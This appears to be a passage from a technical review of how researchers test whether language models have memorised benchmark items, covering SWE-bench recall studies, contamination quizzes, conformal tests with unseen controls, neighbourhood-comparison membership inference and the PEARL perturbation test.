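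Liang and colleagues use the newer issues to separate memory of a task, which helps only with that task, from knowledge of its repository, which should help with old and new issues alike. In the right-hand column, o3's score falls by 20 points between SWE-bench Verified and newer issues from the same projects, and by only three more for other projects. This looks like memory of the tasks. However, reviewers had selected the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions, which may make the file easier to name. The second row avoids that problem, and its gap to the newer issues is still 13 points. Even so, the repositories have changed over time, so the model's knowledge of their files may be out of date for new issues. A stricter control would use only new issues about files that have kept their names and contents since before the model's training.

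A second study, *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025), found a much larger gap. The model had to name every file that the fix changed, given only the issue. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this for 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 12% in BeetleBox, a collection of issues from other projects, and 12% and 17% in two sets from SWE-rebench, which adds new issues over time.

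Much of this gap could come from the number of files in each fix. When Claude found at least one correct file, it found all of them about nine times out of ten on SWE-bench Verified but fewer than three times out of ten on BeetleBox, which suggests that BeetleBox fixes involve more files. If one correct file is enough, the scores are 73% on SWE-bench Verified and 43% on BeetleBox.

In the same experiment, Prathifkumar and colleagues also added a list of the repository's file paths to the prompt. With the list, Claude found at least one correct file for 87% of the SWE-rebench issues from January 2025 and 84% of those in SWE-bench Verified. Without it, the figures were 35% and 73%. Claude could evidently match the newer issues to files once it knew the files' names. Its advantage on SWE-bench Verified without the list may therefore come largely from knowing the repositories' file names rather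 than the tasks.

### Recalling the fix itself

The details of a patch are harder to infer than the name of a file. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that a fix had changed and asked models to rewrite them from the issue, the functions' names and the rest of the file. They measured the share of five-token sequences in the output that also occurred in the true code. For Claude 4 Opus, this share was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on other projects.

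A fix usually leaves most of a function unchanged, so a model can score well here by remembering the old code. Liang and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the output's overlap with the faulty version from its overlap with the fixed version. The Claude models' output was a few percentage points closer to the fixed version on SWE-bench Verified, while most models' output was closer to the faulty version on the newer issues. The effect is small, but the subtraction separates memory of the fix from memory of the repository without needing a perfectly matched set of new issues.

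Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, graded how much of the fix a model could recall. Human experts split each SWE-bench Verified issue into pieces, ordered from broad to specific. The model first saw the task's identifier and a few broad pieces, and the experts then revealed more in each round. After every round they compared the model's output with the real fix and looked for correct details that the prompt had not yet contained. They sorted the results into four grades:

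- no valid recall
- the affected files or symbols (names of functions, classes and variables)
- the logic of the repair
- actual lines of the patch, or details of the tests

For every model they tested, more than 65% of the tasks showed some recall, and more than 18% reached the highest grade.

The lower grades are weak evidence of memory. A programmer who knows the project can often name the file, and a clear description of a fault often implies the fix. Lines of the patch and details of hidden tests are much harder to infer, although a one-line fix may have only one natural form. Chen and colleagues did not repeat this experiment on issues the models could not have seen, so nobody knows how often a capable model would reach each grade without memory. Experts could find out by grading a mixture of old and new issues without knowing which were which.

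OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a similar, automated procedure. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task to extract details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Because GPT-5 could see the fix and might reveal it, one judge model looked for details new to the conversation, and another checked the strongest cases for leaks.

Some of the published examples are stronger evidence than others that a model memorised the task. Given only the identifier `django__django-11099`, Gemini 3 Flash described the fault and wrote out the patch with the right line numbers. Programming skill alone could not produce that from a project's name and a number. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and a condition that a fix had deleted from Astropy, an astronomy library. Those lines had been in the public code before the fix, so the model may have remembered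 the repository rather than the task. OpenAI gives no overall rate for SWE-bench Verified, but it reports that the same procedure found rarer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, a different benchmark, and none with a complete patch.

OpenAI also found that some tasks in SWE-bench Verified were recall tests by accident. Its engineers examined 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue does not mention. A model can pass only if it remembers that name or happens to choose it, perhaps by following the project's naming style. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which was also missing from the issue, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that Django may have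 added it around version 4.1. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the technical report that accompanies the model) describes how Anthropic looked for memorisation in patches written under normal test conditions. A Claude-based auditor gives each patch a probability of memorisation. It considers copied code and distinctive comments, and discounts any overlap that a competent solver would produce anyway. The discount serves the same purpose as g, but relies on a model's judgement of what competent solvers write.

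### Disguising the repository

Chen and colleagues also measured how much models depend on familiar repositories when the models can read the code. They reworded the issues, renamed the project's files and symbols, reordered the definitions within files, and rewrote code near the fix. The class name `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. They ran the project's tests to confirm that the reordered and rewritten code worked as before and still contained the fault.

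With all four changes, the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that GPT-5.4-mini solved fell from 46.8% to 35.6%. Scores for three other models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, with the largest drop on a subset chosen for strong signs of recall. Renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points in the three models tested on it, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2.0. The models therefore seem to depend much more on the names in the repository than on the wording of the task.

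Names also carry useful information, since `QuerySet` tells a programmer something about what the class does and `LedgerSuite` is misleading. To check whether the disguise just makes tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 issues from March 2026, which appeared after GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. That is too few to rule out an effect similar to the one on SWE-bench Verified, because the same proportional loss would have been only four or five tasks. The number of actions the model took is more informative. The disguise increased it by 76% on SWE-bench Verified and by 8% on the new issues.

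### Recognising the original among reworded copies

A model may recognise a text that it cannot reproduce. *Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2025) tests for this recognition with five-option questions. The options are the original item, three copies in which GPT-4 has replaced some words with synonyms, and "none of these". The model has to pick the original. Because it replies with a single letter, filters that stop it from reproducing copyrighted text do not block its answer.

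Models also tend to choose certain positions in a list regardless of the options' content. Golchin and Surdeanu therefore first give the model a quiz in which all four texts are reworded copies. On 100 items from AG News, a set of news articles, GPT-4 chose A 29 times, "none of these" 71 times, and B, C and D never. If the originals had been in position A, some of the correct answers would have come from GPT-4's preference for that position. In the real quiz, Golchin and Surdeanu put the originals only in positions that the model chose less than a fifth of the time in the first quiz, and they repeat the quiz for each such position. GPT-4 picked the original 88 times when it was in position B, 80 times in C and 75 times in D.

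Golchin and Surdeanu report the best result as the upper estimate of contamination. For the lower estimate they use Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of originals the model picked, and $p_e$ is how often it chose the same position in the quiz without originals. This is the formula for m given earlier, with the position habit in place of g. If a model picks 87% of the originals and had chosen that position 8% of the time, the lower estimate is 0.79/0.92, or 85.9%. For AG News, $p_e$ is zero and both estimates are 88%. Taking the best of several positions raises the result, because it favours the luckiest run.

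The correction removes the effect of position, but a model could also identify the original by its style. People tend to choose natural words, and GPT-4's synonyms may fit slightly less well. The quiz without originals cannot measure a preference for natural wording, because it contains no natural text for the model to choose. To measure it, testers need originals that the model has never seen, reworded in the same way.

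Golchin and Surdeanu ran such a check with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which they trained further on 1,000 items from each of two recent datasets. The upper estimates were 2% to 5% when none of the 100 quiz items came from the added training data, and 70% to 87% when all of them did. When half did, the estimates were 47% to 49%. The published precision and recall show that these were so close to 50% because errors in both directions partly cancelled out. In the worst case, GPT-3.5 missed 15 of the 50 items it had trained on and picked the original for 13 of the 50 it had not trained on, a false-positive rate of 26%.

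The quiz produces far higher estimates of contamination than the guided completions that Golchin and Surdeanu had used before. On the test or validation splits of seven datasets, its estimates for GPT-4 ranged from 51% to 95%, while GPT-4 completed at most 15% of the items exactly or nearly exactly. We would expect some of this difference if recognising a text is easier than reproducing it. But GPT-4 also wrote the reworded copies and might recognise its own substitutions, and the check with unseen items covered only GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The study still needs a control that quizzes GPT-4 on texts written after its training, with another model supplying the synonyms.

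## When does a model reproduce text it has not memorised?

A chatbot will repeat almost any sentence if the user types "Repeat after me" and then the sentence. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the example of the first line of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The line is very probably in the chatbot's training data, but the reply shows only that the chatbot can copy from its prompt. Cooper and colleagues asked the chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat the first 50 tokens of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data, and of 3,000 newer entries. It repeated 70.1% of the older texts exactly and 70.6% of the newer ones. Someone who tested only the older texts might have mistaken this copying for a recall rate of 70%.

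Serious tests can fail in the same way when the prompt reveals part of the answer. In 2024, Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed counting a text as memorised if a computer search can find a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. Using a slightly looser criterion for success, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt that made Llama 2 13B produce a famous 17-token saying by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. The second prompt contained several words from the remark.

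Cooper criticises the copyright study *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) on similar grounds. Its main result is that fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. The researchers gave the models a summary of each passage, collected 100 attempts, and counted every run of five or more words that also occurred anywhere in the book. The summaries supplied names, events and some exact phrases. The researchers discounted five-word runs that were also in the prompt, but a model could still rebuild a sentence from separate words in the summary. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, reflect memorisation. Nobody knows how much of the 85–90% reflects memorisation, because the researchers didn't repeat the procedure on books published after the models were trained.

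### Predictable remainders

A prompt can make the remainder easy to guess even without containing any of it. When about 80% of the $2^{24}$ problem is shown, the prefix ends "is it true that $2^{24}$ is", and the model has to supply "a perfect nth power?". The prefix has already introduced n as a whole number greater than 1, so a model that has learned some number theory could guess this ending.

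A model is less likely to reproduce a longer passage by guessing, because it has to guess more words correctly. If it has an 80% chance of guessing each word correctly, it will complete four words 41% of the time, eight words 17% of the time, and 25 words 0.4% of the time. Researchers who study how models leak their training data therefore usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, which Cooper estimates at about 37 words. Benchmark questions are rarely long enough for that. According to Anand, when testers show a model 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the median remainder is 11 words.

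Some remainders are predictable because their wording is common. The instruction "Express your answer as a common fraction" occurs 6,519 times in the training data of OLMo 2. *Train Once, Answer All* reports that when a small OLMo 2 model was given the first 25 tokens of each document, many of the documents it could continue word for word were software licences and other boilerplate. *Apertus* reports high ROUGE-L scores for tables, recipe lists and contents pages, and attributes them to the model having learned a template. The effect appeared mainly where a 500-token remainder contained no more than 200 different tokens.

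When a problem ends in a stock phrase, the model may well have memorised the phrase, but completing it doesn't show that the model has seen that problem.

### How often unseen problems trigger the test

Anand measured these effects in seven open models: two each from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, two that DeepSeek fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math, and Olmo 3 7B, the successor to OLMo 2. All are chat or reasoning versions. Anand tested them on MATH-500, with the 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026 as unseen controls. Anand fixed four hypotheses before the main experiment and reports that three held and one failed.

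Models were given 60% of each MATH-500 problem to complete, and a rule flagged any completion with a ROUGE-L score of 0.75 or more. The rule flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of the problems with at most eight words left, but on 5.5% of those with at least 25 words left. For the five models outside the Qwen2.5 family, the rate fell from between 10% and 17% to zero. Depending on the model, problems with at most eight words left accounted for 49% to 73% of all flags.

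This pattern alone does not prove that the flags on short remainders are false. A model that has memorised a problem imperfectly is also more likely to get through eight words than 25 without a slip. Short remainders here come from short problems, too, and people may copy those more often. The AIME problems give more direct evidence. These are the percentages of false alarms across all seven models:

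| Share of the problem shown | Exact match | ROUGE-L of 0.75 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 2.1 |
| 80% | 8.6 | 13.1 |

Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is left to complete when a model is shown the first 80% of the problem. In that case, even a word-for-word match is weak evidence of memorisation. Training on the test problems doesn't explain the result, although three of the models are recent enough to have trained on the 2025 set. On the 2026 problems, which are newer than every model, exact match still raised false alarms in 6.2% of cases at 80%.

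Anand had expected stock endings to explain at least 30% of the flags on MATH-500. To test this, the audit compared each continuation with the remainders of other problems of similar length. If a model had written a typical ending, its continuation should have resembled some of those about as closely as it resembled the true remainder. Only 21% of the 384 flags disappeared under this comparison. Anand concludes that in most of the short cases the prefix determines the remainder, for example when the last words restate a quantity the problem has already defined. But memorised remainders would survive this comparison as well as guessable ones, so the audit needed another test to distinguish them.

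### Comparison with other model families

If the prefix gives the remainder away, other models should be able to complete it too. Anand therefore kept a flag only if the median ROUGE-L score of models from other families on the same problem was below 0.5. These are the percentages of MATH-500 problems flagged before and after the comparison, with 40%, 60% and 80% of each problem shown:

| Model | Before: 40% | 60% | 80% | After: 40% | 60% | 80% |
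|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.0 | 22.6 | 35.8 | 9.8 | 11.4 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.4 | 14.6 | 24.6 | 3.6 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek distilled 7B | 2.8 | 9.8 | 19.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek distilled 1.5B | 1.6 | 5.8 | 14.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.6 | 9.4 | 21.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.8 | 6.6 | 13.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2.4 | 8.0 | 18.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

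Before the comparison, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B nearly triples as the prefix grows. Afterwards it stays close to 11%, as we would expect if longer prefixes mostly made more remainders guessable. A signal specific to Qwen2.5 remains at every prefix length. Greater ability is unlikely to explain this signal, because more flags remain for the smaller Qwen2.5 model than for the newer and larger Qwen3 4B.

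The comparison can also remove real memorisation. MATH-500 is public, and if several families have memorised the same problem, their completions make it look predictable. This could well have happened here, since Wu and colleagues found that the base versions of Qwen3 complete many MATH-500 problems exactly, and the DeepSeek models descend from Qwen2.5-Math. The figures after the comparison are therefore a better guide to what is distinctive about a family than to the total it has memorised.

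### Setting the threshold with unseen texts

A fixed threshold such as 0.75 can be strict for one benchmark and lax for another. Cooper and colleagues replace it with a conformal test, which ranks the tested item among matched controls.

The tester first fixes the model, the prompt, the decoding rule and the score, and chooses an acceptable false-positive rate, α. The tester then collects N matched controls, applies the same procedure to each of them and to the item, and counts the controls that score at least as high as the item. The p-value is

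$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls scoring at least as high as the item}}{N+1}$$

and the tester claims memorisation if p is no greater than α. Suppose there are 99 controls and two of them score at least as high as the item. Then p is (1 + 2)/100, or 0.03. With α at 5% the tester would claim that the model has memorised the item, and with α at 1% the tester would make no claim.

The formula works because an unseen item from the same source as the controls is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 3% chance of landing in the top three. An item that ties with a control is ranked below it, which can only make a false positive less likely. The argument does not depend on how the scores are distributed or why a model might score highly. In the "repeat after me" experiment, the controls score as highly as the tested texts, so the test does not indicate memorisation.

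The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 99 controls the smallest possible p-value is 1%, and with Anand's 60 AIME problems it would be 1/61, or 1.6%. The guarantee also covers only one item at a time. A tester who allows a 5% error rate on 500 problems the model has not seen will flag about 25 of them on average. Keeping the chance of any false claim below 5% would take at least 9,999 controls under the standard Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of items.

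For a whole benchmark, it is often more useful to compare the rates at which a model reproduces text from inside and outside its training data. Cooper and colleagues did this with the base version of OLMo 2 32B. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, which were in the training data, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after the training data ends. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether greedy decoding produced exactly the next 10 or 50 tokens.

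| Length of the remainder | Members completed | False-positive floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The floor is the lowest false-positive rate that the controls can certify, and it nearly equals the share of controls that the model completed. At 10 tokens, the floor is about a quarter of the 7.54% completion rate for members. A study that tested only members would have counted all of these completions as memorised. At 50 tokens, the model completed only one control, and that passage contained older text that was in the training data.

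Longer remainders are harder to reproduce, but they make memorisation much easier to recognise. The table seems to favour short remainders, since 7.54% exceeds the floor by much more than 0.74% does, but its two rows have very different false-positive rates. The tester cannot adjust these rates because greedy decoding gives only a yes or no. Cooper and colleagues therefore also scored the passages by the probability of the whole remainder, and set a separate threshold for each length so that the false-positive rate was 0.1% in both cases. The threshold was above 95% for 10-token remainders, because the model found many unseen ones very easy to predict, and only about 0.0009% for 50-token remainders. After subtracting the false-positive rate, they could attribute 1.06% of the 10-token remainders and 2.64% of the 50-token ones to memorisation.

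### What the guarantee needs

The test's guarantee holds only if the controls are unseen and resemble the tested items. Recent controls may not be unseen. Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of their 5,000 controls contained text from before the cutoff. Removing them raised the estimated memorisation rate for 50-token remainders from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest threshold. The AIME problems may have the same weakness, because the evaluation project MathArena found that similar versions of several of the 2025 problems were online before the contest.

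Such errors make the test too conservative, because a memorised control scores highly and raises the threshold. Poor matching is more dangerous, because if the controls are harder to predict than the tested items, the threshold is too low and the true false-positive rate can exceed the chosen one.

That is a concern for MATH-500 and AIME, because AIME problems tend to be longer and the same percentage leaves a longer remainder. With 60% shown, the five models outside the Qwen2.5 family completed 1.2% to 3.0% of the MATH-500 problems exactly, but none of the AIME problems. Some of those completions may be lucky guesses, which would rarely succeed on AIME, so the false-positive rate of exact match on MATH-500 could be a few per cent instead of zero. This would hardly affect the result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which completed more than half of MATH-500, but it matters for a model that completes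 3%. Testing the models on new problems with the same style and length as those in MATH-500 would measure the false-positive rate.

Sometimes no closely matched control text can exist. Cooper and colleagues give the example of the Sherlock Holmes stories, whose author is dead. In such cases, they suggest using a broader set of controls, such as other mysteries, and stating clearly what the comparison was.

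### Discounting common phrases

Tiwari and colleagues try to separate memorisation from predictability without unseen controls. They start from the observation that a model might complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" simply because the name is a common placeholder. If so, the name should also be fairly probable after other prefixes. Their measure, prior-aware memorisation, compares the two probabilities. For a prefix p, its remainder s, and c prefixes $q_1, \dots, q_c$ drawn at random from the training data, the ratio is

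$$R = \frac{P(s \mid p)}{\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} P(s \mid q_i)}$$

If a remainder has a probability of 0.2 after its own prefix and averages 0.1 after random ones, R is 2, and the remainder is common. If the average is 0.0001, R is 2,000, and the remainder is specific to this prefix. Tiwari and colleagues call a sequence memorised if R and the remainder's probability after its own prefix both exceed set thresholds. Their main experiments used 5,000 random prefixes. The name of Leon Jaworski, a special prosecutor in the Watergate affair, scored 3.0, while a mention of the obscure "Autonomie Club" scored 3,358.

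To check the measure, they compared it with the counterfactual measure on 50 pairs of prefixes and names from Wikipedia text. For each pair, they retrained a model without it and measured how much the probability of the name fell. The correlation between the two measures was 0.71, which is encouraging but leaves about half of the variation unexplained. The result also comes from only 50 short names and a model with 124 million parameters.

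Tiwari and colleagues then applied the measure to larger models from the Llama and OPT families. In the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that counted as memorised by probability alone failed the stricter definition. The upper end comes from four-token names, many of them of famous people and places. Even in a set of 50-token remainders from passages that each occur only once in the Pile, about 40% failed. These percentages depend on the threshold for R, which the researchers set to the average ratio for phrases known to be easy to predict. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee any particular false-positive rate.

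Random prefixes can show whether a remainder is common in general, but not whether this particular prefix makes it predictable. The ending "a perfect nth power?" is extremely improbable after a random web page, so R would be very large even for a model that had worked it out from the rest of the problem. Anand's audit suggests that this kind of predictability is the larger problem in mathematics benchmarks. Prior-aware memorisation is therefore better suited to names and boilerplate than to maths questions. Outsiders would also have to guess what the training data looks like to sample the prefixes, and Tiwari and colleagues have not yet adapted the measure to chat models.

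### Completing text that was not in the training data

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection to recall tests in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text, then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25. A model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for about 152,000 documents. They then deleted every exact copy of these 50-token sequences from the training data and trained a new model on the rest. The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences.

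The surviving completions have fairly ordinary explanations. One consists of questions about the origin and crest of the Irish McSweeney family, in wording that the same website uses for other surnames. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for close variants of a few randomly chosen sequences and found some for every one. They then widened the deletion to any passage that shared at least five consecutive tokens with a sequence on the list. This removed 31% of the training data, and the share of sequences that the retrained model completed fell to about 1%. Most of the remaining completions followed simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case in which a model had produced an unfamiliar text word for word by creative generalisation.

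In a second experiment, the researchers taught models a text without showing it to them intact. They took recent texts, such as a blog post about a quantum computing chip, and created as many as 2,000 damaged versions of each. When about half of the tokens were replaced with random ones, even a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to produce the original word for word. Cutting the text into short overlapping pieces mostly failed to teach models the original.

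Cooper and colleagues reply that near-copies count as training data, so a model that completes a text after training on near-copies of it has memorised it. On their view, such cases do not count against recall tests. They add that a completion is evidence only relative to the procedure and controls used, so the failure of one procedure does not discredit another.

Cooper and colleagues are right about the 40%. For someone checking whether a benchmark score is inflated, it doesn't matter whether the model trained on the exact problem or on a version with a different comma. Liu and colleagues largely agree, since they describe many of these sequences as members under a looser definition. They criticise defining membership by exact overlap.

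However, the reply does not cover the last 1%. Cooper and colleagues allow up to five edits in a near-copy of a 50-token passage. Five edits leave at least 45 tokens unchanged, in at most six stretches, so one stretch must be at least eight tokens long. Deleting everything that shares five consecutive tokens would therefore have removed all such near-copies. The remaining completions are real false alarms, though they are predictable and good controls should detect them. The 1% is not a false-positive rate for ordinary text, because Liu and colleagues tested only sequences that the first model had already completed.

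The experiments are a stronger argument against relying on searches of the training data for overlaps with test items. Developers often run such searches and report the results. For GPT-4, OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters. This kind of search can miss a copy with frequent small changes, and the experiment with damaged texts shows that a model can still learn the original from such copies. If a model completes a long and unpredictable item that the search did not find, the search may well have missed a copy.

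## How do tests work that expect memorised items to react more to changes?

Perturbation tests alter an item instead of asking the model to reproduce it. Some are based on the assumption that a model fits the exact wording of a memorised item, so a small change should reduce its performance more on that item than on text it handles by general skill.

Some invented figures show why changing a word could raise the loss more in a memorised sentence. Suppose a model has memorised a 20-token sentence and gives one of its words a probability of 90%. If a tester replaces that word with a synonym that the model gives a probability of 0.1%, the average loss rises by ln(900)/20, or 0.34, ignoring any effect on later words. In a sentence of the same length that the model has never seen, the original word might have a probability of 30% and the synonym 5%, because both fit. On the same basis, the swap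 then raises the loss by only 0.09.

### Comparing a text with its neighbours

The simplest loss-based test flags every text whose loss is below a threshold. It tends to flag short or repetitive sentences, which are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen them. One remedy is to subtract the loss that a second model, the reference model, gives to the same text. This works well if the reference model was trained on data very similar to the first model's, which outsiders rarely have.

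Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, replaced the reference model with altered copies of the text, which they call neighbours. If L is the loss and $\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_n$ are the neighbours of a text x, they flag x when

$$L(x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\tilde{x}_i) < \gamma$$

where γ is the threshold. As *TRAP* (2026), a paper on private data in language models, explains, the neighbours estimate how likely a text of this shape should be whether or not the model has seen it.

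Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model has a loss of 1.2 on the problem about $2^{24}$. Three neighbours, one of which replaces "true" with "certain", have losses of 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7. Their mean is 1.6, so the difference is −0.4. An unseen stock question, "What is the sum of the first ten odd numbers?", has a loss of 0.8 and its neighbours average 0.9, a difference of −0.1. With the threshold γ at −0.3, the rule flags only the first problem. A test on loss alone would have ranked the stock question as more likely to be in the training data, because its loss is lower.

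The neighbours have to keep the meaning and style of the original. Mattern and colleagues made them with BERT, a model that fills in hidden words. Given only "The movie was" and a gap, BERT may well suggest "bad" where the original had "great". They therefore kept the original word in the input but randomly set about 70% of the numbers that represent it to zero, then took the replacements BERT ranked as most probable. They made 100 neighbours for each text, replacing one word in each.

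They tested the method on a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. They split collections of news summaries, tweets and Wikipedia excerpts in half, fine-tuned the model on one half of each, and kept the other half as non-members. These are the percentages of members that each method found at a false-positive rate of 1%:

| Method | News | Tweets | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 3.50 | 2.08 | 1.06 |
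| Reference model: GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 4.24 | 5.66 | 1.21 |
| Neighbours | 8.29 | 7.35 | 2.32 |
| Reference model trained on a separate part of the same collection | 18.90 | 13.90 | 11.70 |

Comparing a text's loss with the losses of its neighbours is more than twice as successful as using loss alone, and it raises the AUROC on news from 64% to 79%. The method still misses more than 90% of members. Its flags are also less reliable when members are rarer. If half of the news texts are members, about 89% of the flagged texts are members, but if only one text in 100 is a member, about 8% are.

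The method's performance depends heavily on the number of neighbours and how many words are replaced in each. With five neighbours instead of 100, the method found only 2.98% of the news members, fewer than loss alone. Replacing two words instead of one cut the share found from 8.29% to 4.09%, probably because the altered texts were no longer comparable to the original.

Mattern and colleagues also trained the model with differential privacy, which limits how much any single text can influence the result. The detection rate on news fell from 8.29% to about 1.5%, barely above the 1% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the neighbour comparison detects the influence of individual training texts, although private training also makes a model fit its data less closely in general.

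Mattern and colleagues argue that neighbours should be about as likely as the original under any plausible distribution of text. However, a writer chooses each word to fit, and a substitute often fits slightly worse. An unseen text may therefore also have a lower loss than its neighbours, so the threshold γ has to be set using matched controls rather than placed just below zero. Mattern and colleagues also point out that DetectGPT, a detector of machine-written text, uses much the same comparison. If the tested model wrote a benchmark question, the question could have a lower loss than its neighbours without having been in the training data.

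The method is also slow, because it needs 101 passes through the model, one for the original and one for each of 100 neighbours. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes a test that needs two passes, one through the fine-tuned model and one through the same model before fine-tuning. That test works for someone who has both versions and wants to know what the fine-tuning data contained. Neighbourhood comparison needs no earlier version, and researchers still use it as a baseline, as Arkhmammadova and colleagues (2025) do in *Win-k* for small language models. But Mattern and colleagues succeeded with fine-tuning on a small collection, and the method has done little better than chance on the far larger data used in pretraining.

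### Damaging the prompt step by step

In *Memorization or Interpolation?*, Djiré, Kaboré and colleagues (2025) propose a test called PEARL that, unlike neighbourhood comparison, needs only the model's output. They assume that if a model has memorised an item, small changes to the input will strongly affect the model's performance on a task that involves the item. They call this the perturbation sensitivity hypothesis.

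For a completion task, the tester splits a text into an input and the remainder that the model should produce. A program then flips some of the bits, the zeros and ones that encode the input, which might turn "power" into "pnwer". It creates five damaged versions at rising levels, up to about 5% of the tokens. The model writes ten continuations for the intact input and ten for each damaged one, and the tester averages their similarity to the true remainder. If $P_j$ is the average score at level j, with level 0 for the intact input, the sensitivity is the largest fall between neighbouring levels:

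$$S = \max_{0 \le j \le 4}\,(P_j - P_{j+1})$$

PEARL classifies the item as memorised if S exceeds a threshold α.

Suppose the scores for one text are 0.70, 0.65, 0.25, 0.22, 0.20 and 0.18. The largest fall between consecutive scores is 0.40, so PEARL flags the text if the threshold is 0.2. Another text scores 0.40, 0.36, 0.31, 0.27, 0.22 and 0.18. PEARL does not flag it, because it loses 0.22 overall but never more than 0.05 in one step. Djiré and colleagues report a similar contrast for GPT-4o. Its completion of a passage from Shakespeare's *Cymbeline* became abruptly worse once the perturbation passed 2%, while its completion of a BBC story about a humpback whale, which appeared after the model's release, worsened gradually.

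The formula above uses a score, but the one printed in the paper uses the distance between the output and the true remainder, which gives the wrong sign. Distance grows as the output gets worse, so a fall in quality would count as negative and the maximum would select the largest improvement. The values in the paper's appendix mostly fall as the damage increases, as similarities would. The group's later study of code models repeats the printed formula, but its algorithm uses a performance score, like the formula above.

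Taking the largest fall as the sensitivity also means that erratic scores can produce a high value. One of the items that PEARL flagged for GPT-4o comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that OpenAI published. As the damage increases, the item's scores are 0.71, 0.33, 0.18, 0.20, 0.62 and 0.18. Its sensitivity of 0.44 comes from the final fall from 0.62 to 0.18, after the score had risen despite more damage. The position of the flipped bits probably matters, since damaging a function name does more harm than damaging a comment. Testing several randomly damaged inputs at each level would average out this effect, but the ten continuations do not, because they all start from the same damaged input.

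### The experiments with Pythia and GPT-4o

Djiré and colleagues checked PEARL on known data using a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. Their positive examples were 1,000 texts from the Pile, Pythia's training data. They fine-tuned the model on these texts repeatedly to make it memorise them. Their negative examples were 1,000 texts from RefinedWeb, a different collection. They chose α = 0.2 because it gave a false-positive rate of 4% on RefinedWeb. After ten rounds of fine-tuning, PEARL flagged just over 20% of the Pile texts and about 2% of the RefinedWeb texts.

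Djiré and colleagues do not give an overall accuracy. If all the Pile texts count as memorised, these rates mean that PEARL classified about 59% of the 2,000 texts correctly, against 50% for a test that never flags anything. This figure may understate PEARL's accuracy, because ten rounds of fine-tuning may not have made the model memorise every text. PEARL is better described as a test that misses most of the Pile texts but raises few false alarms.

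Even so, the design made the task easier in two ways. First, the model had just seen these texts repeatedly, whereas a real model may see a benchmark question only a few times, long before training ends. Second, the two groups of texts came from different collections. The Pile mixes books, papers and program code with web pages, while RefinedWeb consists of web pages, so some of the gap could reflect the kind of text. This difference can't explain the whole gap, because the share of flagged Pile texts grew with each stage of fine-tuning while the RefinedWeb share stayed low. Randomly splitting one collection, as Mattern and colleagues did, would have avoided the problem.

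At the same threshold, PEARL flagged more items as memorised in larger models: 110 with the 410-million-parameter model, 171 with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and 259 with a 6.9-billion-parameter model. This agrees with earlier evidence that larger models memorise more, but larger models may also complete the unchanged text better, which leaves more room for their performance to drop when the text is changed.

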